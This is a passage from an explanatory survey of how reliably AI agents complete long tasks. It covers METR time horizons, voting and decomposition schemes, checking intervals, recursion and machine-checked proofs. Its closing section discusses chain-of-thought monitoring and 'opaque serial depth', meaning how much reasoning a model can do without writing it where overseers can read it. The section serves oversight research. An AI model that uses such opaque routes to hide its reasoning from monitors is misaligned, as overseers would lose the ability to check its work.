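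A running total exists only in the text, so correcting the history also corrects the total, but an agent's mistakes can remain in files or databases. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had stored a wrong value, edited their histories, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The new model got 66% of the remaining targets right when a note identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. When the researchers instead rewrote the history as if the agent had stored the right value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The wrong value was still stored, but the new model no longer had a record of the mistake.

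## Measurements of agents on long real-world tasks

An agent repairing a large program chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can count them in advance. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, therefore measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it. Its tests let models reason at length, run programs and check the results, unlike tests that require immediate answers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

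METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method behind most of METR's published results. The 228 tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. If no times are usable, an expert estimates the length.

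Each agent is a model combined with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. The agent attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as pass or fail. METR also looks for attempts that passed without doing the task.

METR then fits each model's results with the same kind of logistic curve that *Think Fast* uses for immediate answers. The curve's parameters are the 50% horizon *h* and the steepness *β*. The horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). For 80%, that is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so if *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

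A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. For the same reason, human time doesn't measure how many steps the agent takes. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, recorded human time and the expected number of tool calls separately for each task, because a pilot study had shown that the two can differ greatly between kinds of work.

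METR tries to leave out tasks that are long only because they have many independent parts. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Long tasks in the suite therefore probably contain long chains of dependent steps, but nobody has measured how long those chains are.

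### From minutes to a working week

The first four horizons in this table come from METR's estimates with the 228-task suite, and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
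| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR originally estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. For models since 2023, the larger suite gives a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months.

The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 had solved most of the suite. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the then-unreleased Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities.

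Kinniment and colleagues' 20 November update adds tasks that should take people far longer. Faisal, citing The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra is among the models whose time horizon reaches a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

A 40-hour week is almost 700 times as long as GPT-4's horizon. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different task suites. But according to OpenAI, Astra has at most about twice as many layers as GPT-4, so the number of layers clearly doesn't determine how long a task an agent can finish.

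### The half-life hypothesis

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents' success rates might have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. On this hypothesis, an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human, however long the task is. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life. This is the compounding-error formula *p*^*t*, with minutes in place of steps. The hypothesis would make sense if long tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

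If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times as long, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 as long.

Published horizons don't match the first of these predictions. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's original figures for o3 and GPT-5, which come from an earlier suite of 170 tasks. METR's later analysis gives approximate figures for Opus 4.6:

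| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 0.1 | 3.9 hours |

In all three cases, success falls off earlier than the hypothesis predicts, and then more slowly. A Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall over the course of a task, matches GPT-5's two horizons only if the hazard at 100 minutes is about half the hazard at ten minutes.

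But these horizons depend on the choice of curve, and a few failures on easy tasks can change them a lot. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the fitted curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, so their ratio rose from about 0.1 to at least 0.22. METR also found that predictions for tasks held out of the fit were most accurate when all models shared one value of *β*, which would give them all the same ratio. The differences between the three models' ratios may therefore be mostly noise.

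A good fit wouldn't confirm the hypothesis either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a constant hazard and METR's logistic curve to results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two methods ranked the models similarly and produced horizons of similar size. The paper treats METR-style horizons as summaries of performance on a particular benchmark, not as measurements of how a model's reasoning fails.

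### Tasks that an agent always passes or always fails

Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length would explain the low ratios. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of passing every task at its horizon, it would pass all six attempts on fewer than 2% of tasks and fail all six on another 2% or less. Even at 90 minutes, the easy end of the range, it would pass all six on only about 7% of tasks under a constant hazard. So whether GPT-5 finishes a two-hour task depends mostly on the task, and much less on chance errors along the way.

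A mixture like this lowers the ratio even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks belong to an easy kind with a half-life of ten hours, and half to a hard kind with a half-life of 30 minutes:

| Task length | Success on easy kind | Success on hard kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 98% | 63% | 80% |
| 97 minutes | 89% | 11% | 50% |

The 80% horizon is about 0.21 times the 50% horizon, close to o3's ratio. Failures on the hard tasks lower the average early, and then the easy tasks keep it from falling much further.

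The published ratios therefore rule out a single hazard for all tasks, but they can't show whether errors arrive at a constant rate within a task. Testing this would require lengthening a task without changing its difficulty, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals.

### How reliable the horizons are

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, as METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal writes that most human times in the new suite are estimates.

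Measured task times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise makes the fitted curve too flat, because some tasks that look short are really long and some that look long are really short. Correcting for it might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR can't rule out much smaller or larger effects. Opus 4.6's ratio would then rise from about 0.1 to 0.17, still well below 0.32.

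The measured horizon also depends on which tasks are included. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

The growth trend is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the task lengths as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because if all tasks were twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The data could not rule out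 that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate.

Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans increases its difficulty by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 models with a flexible curve that all the models shared, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's curve did. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but increased steadily with each doubling outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the plotted horizons have grown exponentially.

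Their flat stretch is also hard to reconcile with a constant chance of failure per minute. If an agent had a half-life of 30 minutes, its success rate should fall from 95% on two-minute tasks to 50% on half-hour tasks.

### The missing 99% horizon

People who need an agent to work reliably would want to know its 99% horizon, but METR publishes only the 50% and 80% figures. Measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Mistakes in the benchmark would also matter much more. If scoring programs rejected correct work on 1% of the tasks, even a perfect agent could pass only 99%.

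METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the other two, because those have followed similar trends, but its present level is guesswork. For GPT-5, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of two minutes. Fitting a curve through both published horizons gives 29 seconds with a logistic curve and about 14 seconds with a Weibull curve. METR found that logistic and Weibull curves predict held-out results about equally well, so the existing data don't show which figure is closer.

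### Success on every attempt

Another way to measure reliability is to repeat the same task. Khanal and colleagues use pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts. They cite an earlier result for GPT-4o on a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop, where the model succeeded on 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others, as GPT-5 was on METR's.

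Khanal and colleagues gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task in each of two scaffolds. They scored the share of subtasks that an agent completed, weighted by importance. For software, this score fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. For document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

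The scoring gives partial credit, so the decline in software isn't simply a result of requiring every part to be right. The difference between the two fields also suggests that the time a task takes a person doesn't by itself cause agents to fail. A person needs longer to process a larger set of files, but an agent can sometimes handle it with much the same short program it would use for a smaller set.

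Khanal and colleagues also looked for meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. They found them in up to 19% of runs, most often with the strongest models, and attribute this to those models' ambitious strategies. However, their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within five steps, so it could mistake a change of plan for a meltdown and would miss an agent that keeps repeating the same call.

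Changing the scaffold removes some of this inconsistency. *FIRE* (Agarwal, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on 87 command-line tasks, using a scaffold that added short instructions or blocked certain actions at points where earlier runs had gone wrong. With this scaffold, the strongest version, Sol, solved 73.6% of tasks on both of two attempts, up from 64.4%. The share it solved at least once changed by only 1.2 percentage points, so the scaffold mostly made Sol more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

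Agarwal also ran a randomised experiment to test whether the content of the instructions mattered. Agents succeeded on 61% of eligible tasks with the real instructions, 39% with none, and 36% with sham instructions given at the same moments. With general advice to verify or reconsider the work, they succeeded on 39–43%, little better than with no instructions. The model's weights were the same throughout, so these failures can't have come from a fixed limit in the network.

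### Longer versions of the same task

*Staying on Task* (2026), a benchmark from September, comes closer to isolating length, because it keeps the kind of task the same and gives models more items to process. Every model that could do the tasks at all became steadily less accurate:

| Model | Accuracy at 4,000 tokens | Accuracy at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (the best model) | 0.909 | 0.554 |
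| Qwen-122B | 0.883 | 0.441 |

At the longest length, Qwen-122B scored only 0.03 higher than a model less than a third of its size. Averaged over all models, accuracy fell by 62.8% in relative terms.

When the models had to sort long identifiers, they were much better at keeping their output in order than at putting the right identifier in each position. They could evidently sort, but often sorted the wrong items, which suggests that they misread the input or lost track of it. Removing the numbers that labelled the items lowered average accuracy by a further 16.2%. Labels also helped in the experiments on multiplication and alliances, so part of the decline seems to come from finding the right item in a long text. More items mean both more steps and more text, so the benchmark can't fully separate their effects.

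Some newer benchmarks make each stage depend on the one before. In *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs that simulate chains of 4 to 13 mechanical stages, each of which has to set off the next. A judge model scores every stage and handover from 0 to 10, and the benchmark averages these scores. The average measures how well a typical stage works, but not whether the whole machine does. If nine out of ten segments are perfect and one fails completely, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 even though the chain is broken.

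Peng and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra repair technical errors that stopped other models' programs from running. Many more programs then ran, but their scores for structure and motion improved only modestly. An agent that assumes a stage is correct because its program runs could easily build the next stage on a mistake.

### Work that a program can't score

The tasks in METR's main suite are clearly specified and automatically scored. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their output as a whole instead of relying on tests.

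The November update adds a few tasks that call for judgment, including designing evaluations for METR's own use. METR's staff found none of the results useful, but Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, links this weakness to training, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. On verifiable tasks, by contrast, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1.

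Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own employees give to models. Faisal puts the resulting 80% horizons at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long.

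The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam estimated these models' METR horizons from their scores on a separate index of AI ability, because METR had not measured them directly. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar weakness. None of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI expects of its employees on real work tasks.

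Failures of judgment can have little to do with the number of steps. When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. An agent that makes such a choice at the start can carry out every later step correctly and still produce the wrong result. It may also be less likely to recover than an agent with a bug in its code, because its mistake doesn't cause a test to fail.

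## Dividing long tasks into short, checked steps

In decomposition, an ordinary program splits a long task into small parts and calls the model separately for each one, passing on only what that part needs. Each call reads a short prompt, so self-conditioning on a long history of mistakes can't build up. The program can check a result before anything else depends on it. It can also run the same step several times and compare the answers, which rarely works for whole runs because two long runs seldom agree at every step. The model's weights don't change, so any gain comes from how the system divides and checks the work.

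### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Each call gave the model the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move and, on the moves in between, to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replied with one move and the resulting position, and the program copied both into the next prompt.

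The program asked for each move at least three times and continued until one answer had three more votes than any other. It also discarded replies that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, because these often contained confused reasoning. In one such reply, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of another disk. It found three "legal" moves where the strategy allowed only one, and kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. About 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with on the order of 1 in 1,000 shorter replies.

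The system made every move correctly. When models had to write out the whole solution in one run, they typically failed at eight disks, which takes only 255 moves.

### The voting formula

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer leads by *k* votes. With *k* = 3, one way for the right answer to win is the sequence right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability *p*⁴(1 − *p*). Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*(1 − *p*)⁴. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second.

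Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, and the winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to 1, so it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

A run of *s* steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power *s*. For the 20-disk puzzle and a model that gets 99% of moves right, the formula gives:

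| Required lead *k* | Odds of choosing the right move | Average votes per move | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 1 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 2.04 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 3.06 | 34% |
| 4 | About 96 million to 1 | 4.08 | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three because their model was more accurate than this. They estimated its error rate from 10,000 randomly chosen moves and aimed for a 95% chance of success. A lead of three is enough for that if the model gets fewer than about 0.37% of moves wrong.

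Each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds that a step is correct by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 99 in this example, so the run can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 90% chance of success, a lead of two is enough for a thousand steps, four for a million and five for a billion. The billion-step task needs only two and a half times as many votes per step as the thousand-step one. The votes on a step can run in parallel, so each step doesn't have to take longer.

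By the paper's cost formula, putting many steps in each call is expensive. If a call covers *m* steps, its vote counts towards the correct answer only if every step is right, which multiplies the cost by about 1/*p*^(*m* − 1), where *p* is the accuracy per step. With *p* = 0.99, the cost is multiplied by 1.09 for ten steps, 2.7 for a hundred and about 23,000 for a thousand. At this accuracy, groups of ten would therefore cost little more than single steps. However, the formula assumes that accuracy per step doesn't fall within longer calls, and in practice it often does.

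### Steps that most attempts get wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a wrong answer is more common, more voting makes the system more consistently wrong. For example, suppose a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. The right answer then wins about 23% of the time if voting stops when one answer leads by three votes, and about 2% of the time if it stops at a lead of ten.

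The 20-disk run came close to this at move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong replies the model read one list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and proposed putting disk 13 on disk 14.

Pushkin and Abbé found that such steps can stop a decomposed run altogether. They compared three ways of carrying out a known strategy on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. The model either wrote the whole solution at once, wrote as many moves as it could before restarting from the latest position, or made one move per call. One move per call generally did better than restarting, even though both keep the context short, so isolating each step seems to matter as well as the length of the text. GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles. Its restarts happened at varying points, so it could often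 reach a hard move from an easier one before it.

Most errors in Checkers Jumping came from writing down the new position, not from choosing the move. For example, o4-mini often left out one red piece when copying a long row of identical red pieces, much as other models miscount identical letters in a row. The next call receives only the faulty board, so it can't detect the missing piece. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

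The proposed remedy, LEAD, first asks the model for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, the program accepts that move. If they don't, it asks the model to write out eight consecutive moves, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, and counts each remaining sequence as a vote on the next move until one answer leads by three. Sequences that start earlier approach the hard move from a different position. On GPT-5.2's hardest move with 15 pieces a side, sequences that began at that move got it right half the time, and those that began two moves earlier always got it right.

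This table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle:

| Pieces on each side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Length alone doesn't explain where voting fails. With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces a side, but it solved the 16-piece version, which takes 33 more moves, in 96% of runs. LEAD solved both sizes every time.

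The improvement requires many more tokens. For 13 pieces a side, o4-mini used about 7 million per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with voting and 460,000 with a single call per move. LEAD also misses errors that all the first answers share. With 17 pieces this happened so often that Pushkin and Abbé based the first check on 70 answers instead of 17, and GPT-5.2 then succeeded in 80% of runs. They suggest numbering the pieces so that the model no longer has to copy long identical rows, but they didn't test this.

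### Errors that attempts share

Repeated attempts can also share errors on steps that aren't unusually hard. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this by assuming that, with some probability *ρ*, all attempts at a step have the same outcome. If a single attempt fails with probability *ε*, voting can't reduce the failure rate below *ρε*. In the paper's example, *ε* is 5.5% and the correlation *ρ* is 0.12, so the minimum failure rate is about 0.7%, however many attempts the system makes.

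To have a 50% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle, which takes about a million moves, a system must make shared errors on fewer than about one move in 1.5 million. Meyerson and colleagues found some evidence that errors were independent, since no move went wrong in both of two test runs over the same 10,000 moves. In the full run, however, when the program accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict. Discarding both kinds of reply removed many of the shared errors.

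The effect of correlation is commonly expressed as a number of effective votes, which is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) for *N* attempts with an average error correlation of *ρ*. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3 independent ones. In the study, trying to reduce the correlation by telling different attempts to use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, didn't help.

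*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from one model. High correlation can just reflect that some questions are harder than others, so it doesn't always make voting fail. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Voting fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, which the paper found was common.

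Using different models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, perhaps because some questions contained wrong options that any model trained on similar text would tend to choose. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Different models may be more useful for puzzles like Checkers Jumping, where they had trouble with largely different moves.

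*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that a system should examine the reasoning behind answers instead of only counting them, because agents can make the same errors. This requires a way to recognise a correct step.

### How often to check

If a perfect check can test each step, the program repeats a step until it passes. With *p* = 0.99, each step takes 1.01 attempts on average, however long the task is, so even the logarithmic growth disappears. Shared errors also do less damage, because they can make the program repeat a step many times or get stuck, but can't make it accept a wrong result.

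Checks also cost something, however, so it may be better to run several steps between them. Suppose the program checks after every *L* steps, a check costs as much as *c* steps, and the program redoes the whole segment if the check fails. A segment is correct with probability *p*^*L*, so it takes 1/*p*^*L* attempts on average, each costing *L* + *c*. The cost per completed step is therefore

(*L* + *c*) / (*L* × *p*^*L*).

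This is lowest when *L*(*L* + *c*) = *c*/(−ln *p*). With *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 10, the right-hand side is 995, and the best interval is about 27 steps:

| Steps between checks | Cost compared with one unchecked attempt at each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 times |
| 10 | 2.2 times |
| 27 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 3.0 times |
| 1,000 | About 23,000 times |

The best interval between checks balances the work spent on checking against the work of repeating steps after an error. When a check takes little work compared with the segment before it, this interval is roughly √(c/p) steps, where c is the work of one check, measured in steps, and p is the chance of an error at each step. For example, if a model gets 99.99% of steps right and a check takes as much work as 10 steps, the best interval is about 311 steps, and the total work is about 1.06 times what the steps alone would take.

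In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the best interval between checks, building on earlier work on saving the state of long computations. They estimated the overheads for GPT-6 Astra from one set of runs and predicted the best interval for another. The prediction matched the measured optimum at every level of checking overhead they tested. An ordinary program did the checking in these experiments.

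If the checks are imperfect, the success rate again falls exponentially with task length. Suppose that a check after every 27 steps always accepts correct work but misses 5% of faulty segments. About 24% of segments contain an error, so 1.5% of accepted segments are wrong. A 1,000-step task has about 37 segments, and the chance that all of them are correct is 56%. This is still far more reliable than a run without checks.

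Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, use the mathematics of error-correcting codes to study checks that cover several steps at once. A passing check confirms every step it covers, but a failing check identifies the faulty step only if the system already knows that all the others are right. A group of steps can therefore remain unresolved however many rounds the system runs, unless a further check covers part of the group. The theory assumes that checks may give no result but never approve a wrong step. Software tests can violate this assumption, because faulty code can pass every test.

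### Plans and handovers

In the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping experiments, Meyerson and colleagues supplied a correct strategy and a definition of a step. Most real tasks come with neither. They also tried letting the model choose how to split the problem. In some calls, the model proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems; in others, it voted on the proposals; and in others, it solved the parts and combined them. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. The result is promising, but multiplication has well-known decompositions.

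The information passed between calls also has to be short and complete. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next call needs only the current position and the last move. Someone halfway through debugging a program also needs to know which explanations they have ruled out and why. If the handover omits this, the next call may repeat the work or undo it. Even when the task was to calculate an MD5 digest, runs usually failed early if the system deleted the model's old reasoning.

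When a short handover between steps is enough, the model has much less text to process. Suppose a chain has 1,000 steps and each produces a result of 100 tokens. The model processes about 50 million tokens of earlier results if every call includes the full history, but only about 100,000 if each call includes just the latest result. Zhao and colleagues prove that this total grows with the square of the number of steps when the full history is included, and in proportion to the number of steps when only the latest result is. When they tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of mathematics problems, putting a whole chain into one call used much less input than either step-by-step method but was less reliable.

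### Handing exact work to code

Often the best way to handle thousands of identical steps is to have the model write a program for them. The model has to get a short program right once, and a computer carries out the steps with practically no errors. Mistakes in the program may still affect every step, but a person or a model can look for them by running the program on small cases. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could also have solved the 20-disk puzzle, but they chose the puzzle to test how reliably a system can chain the model's own steps.

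On the rearrangement puzzles from Guo and colleagues, access to exact tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 28% to 90% and made the models about four times as fast. The remaining errors probably came from misdescribing the puzzle to the tool or misreading its output, since the search itself is exact.

Guo and colleagues recommend tools for long exact tasks, but not for open-ended writing or approximate reasoning, which don't require keeping track of a single exact state. Even when a model is reliable enough without code, using code can be worthwhile because it is faster and cheaper. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 can follow 1,000 swaps by reasoning alone, but a simple program could do the same almost instantly and at almost no cost.

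### Calls that make further calls

Some tasks need judgment at every step, so a program can't replace the model. The model can still divide such a task by calling itself. It writes a subproblem, the system runs the model on it in a fresh context, and only the answer returns to the original context. The new call can make further calls.

Yang and colleagues, who proved that recursion can greatly reduce the context each call needs, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to solve logic problems this way. Each call fixed the value of one more variable, simplified the problem, and either answered or passed it on. Guessing would get half of the problems right:

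| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 88% | 65% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 55% | 49% |

The comparison favours the recursive model because only that model was trained specifically for these problems, though not on hard ones. In their second, better-controlled experiment, they trained identical small networks to reproduce complete searches of Go positions on a 4 × 4 board, using recursion, an ordinary chain of thought, or a single context with erasing. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive network reproduced 38.5% without error, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary chain and 5.6% for erasing. So recursion helped the network generalise to longer problems, but most of its long searches still contained mistakes.

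In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) used the same idea without special training. They stored a long input as a variable in a programming environment, and GPT-5 wrote code that could call a smaller model on parts of it. One test involved comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, 44 when it could use code, and 58 when the code could also call the smaller model. The score rose to 76 when those calls could make further calls, to a recursion depth of three, at an average cost of 39 cents per question. However, this test had only 20 questions, and on questions about large collections of code, a depth of three did no better than code without model calls.

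### Proofs that a computer checks

The proof language Lean is well suited to decomposition. A Lean proof consists of many smaller results, each with a formal statement, and later parts rely only on these statements, not the reasoning behind them. For example, according to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP splits into two cases, one using a rank argument and the other diagonalisation. A small program, the kernel, checks every inference and rejects any that doesn't follow. Unlike software tests, it should never approve a faulty step unless it has a bug.

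In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices grows roughly like *n*^(9/4). Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof's Lean code. The proof and the results it depends on take up 257,771 lines, not counting Lean's standard mathematical library. Two separately written checkers accepted all of it, and it contained no unproved placeholders or extra assumptions.

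To have an even chance of writing that many lines correctly in one pass, without corrections, a model would need an error rate below about 1 in 370,000 lines. With a checker, it doesn't need to be that accurate, because it can revise a rejected step as often as necessary. The finished proof contains only the steps that passed the check, so it can't be used to estimate the model's accuracy per step. The number of lines also doesn't measure serial depth, since many of the smaller results don't depend on one another. But such proofs do show that a system combining unreliable model calls with a reliable checker can produce very long arguments in which every step is correct.

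The check covers only what the formal statements express. For example, the same paper includes OpenAI's lower bound for circuits that check whether all items on a list are different. The Lean code proved this bound only for a special kind of network, and the paper explained in ordinary prose how to extend it to standard circuits. OpenAI's original code would have passed even if that explanation had contained a mistake. Go Check Yourself formalized this last step, and both checkers verified it.

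## What the limits mean for overseeing long tasks

A proof checker can decide whether a Lean proof is correct, but most long tasks have no such checker. Someone has to judge the work from the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. The limit on a single forward pass could make this easier, because a model that can't do all its reasoning internally has to write some of it down.

### The argument from necessary text

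Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, take the idea from a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which put it as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". The argument has four premises:

1. A forward pass can perform only a limited number of dependent steps.
2. A model can use the results of its last layers in its first layers only by writing text.
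3. The tasks that overseers worry about need more dependent steps than one forward pass can perform.
4. The text means roughly what a human reader would take it to mean.

If all four are true, the reasoning behind a worrying task has to appear in the text, where a person or another model can find it.

The circuit proofs support the limit on a single pass, but they don't establish how many steps a particular model can perform. In an ordinary transformer, later layers can pass results back to the early layers only through text, but some newer designs have other routes. Opaque serial depth is an attempt to quantify both how many steps a particular model can perform and how much these other routes add.

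### Calculating opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the number of weights, which rules out giant lookup tables.

They then mark some points in the computation as interpretable, such as the tokens a model reads and writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth needed to compute any of these points from the other interpretable points that feed into it. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass on the longest text it accepts, however many tokens it writes.

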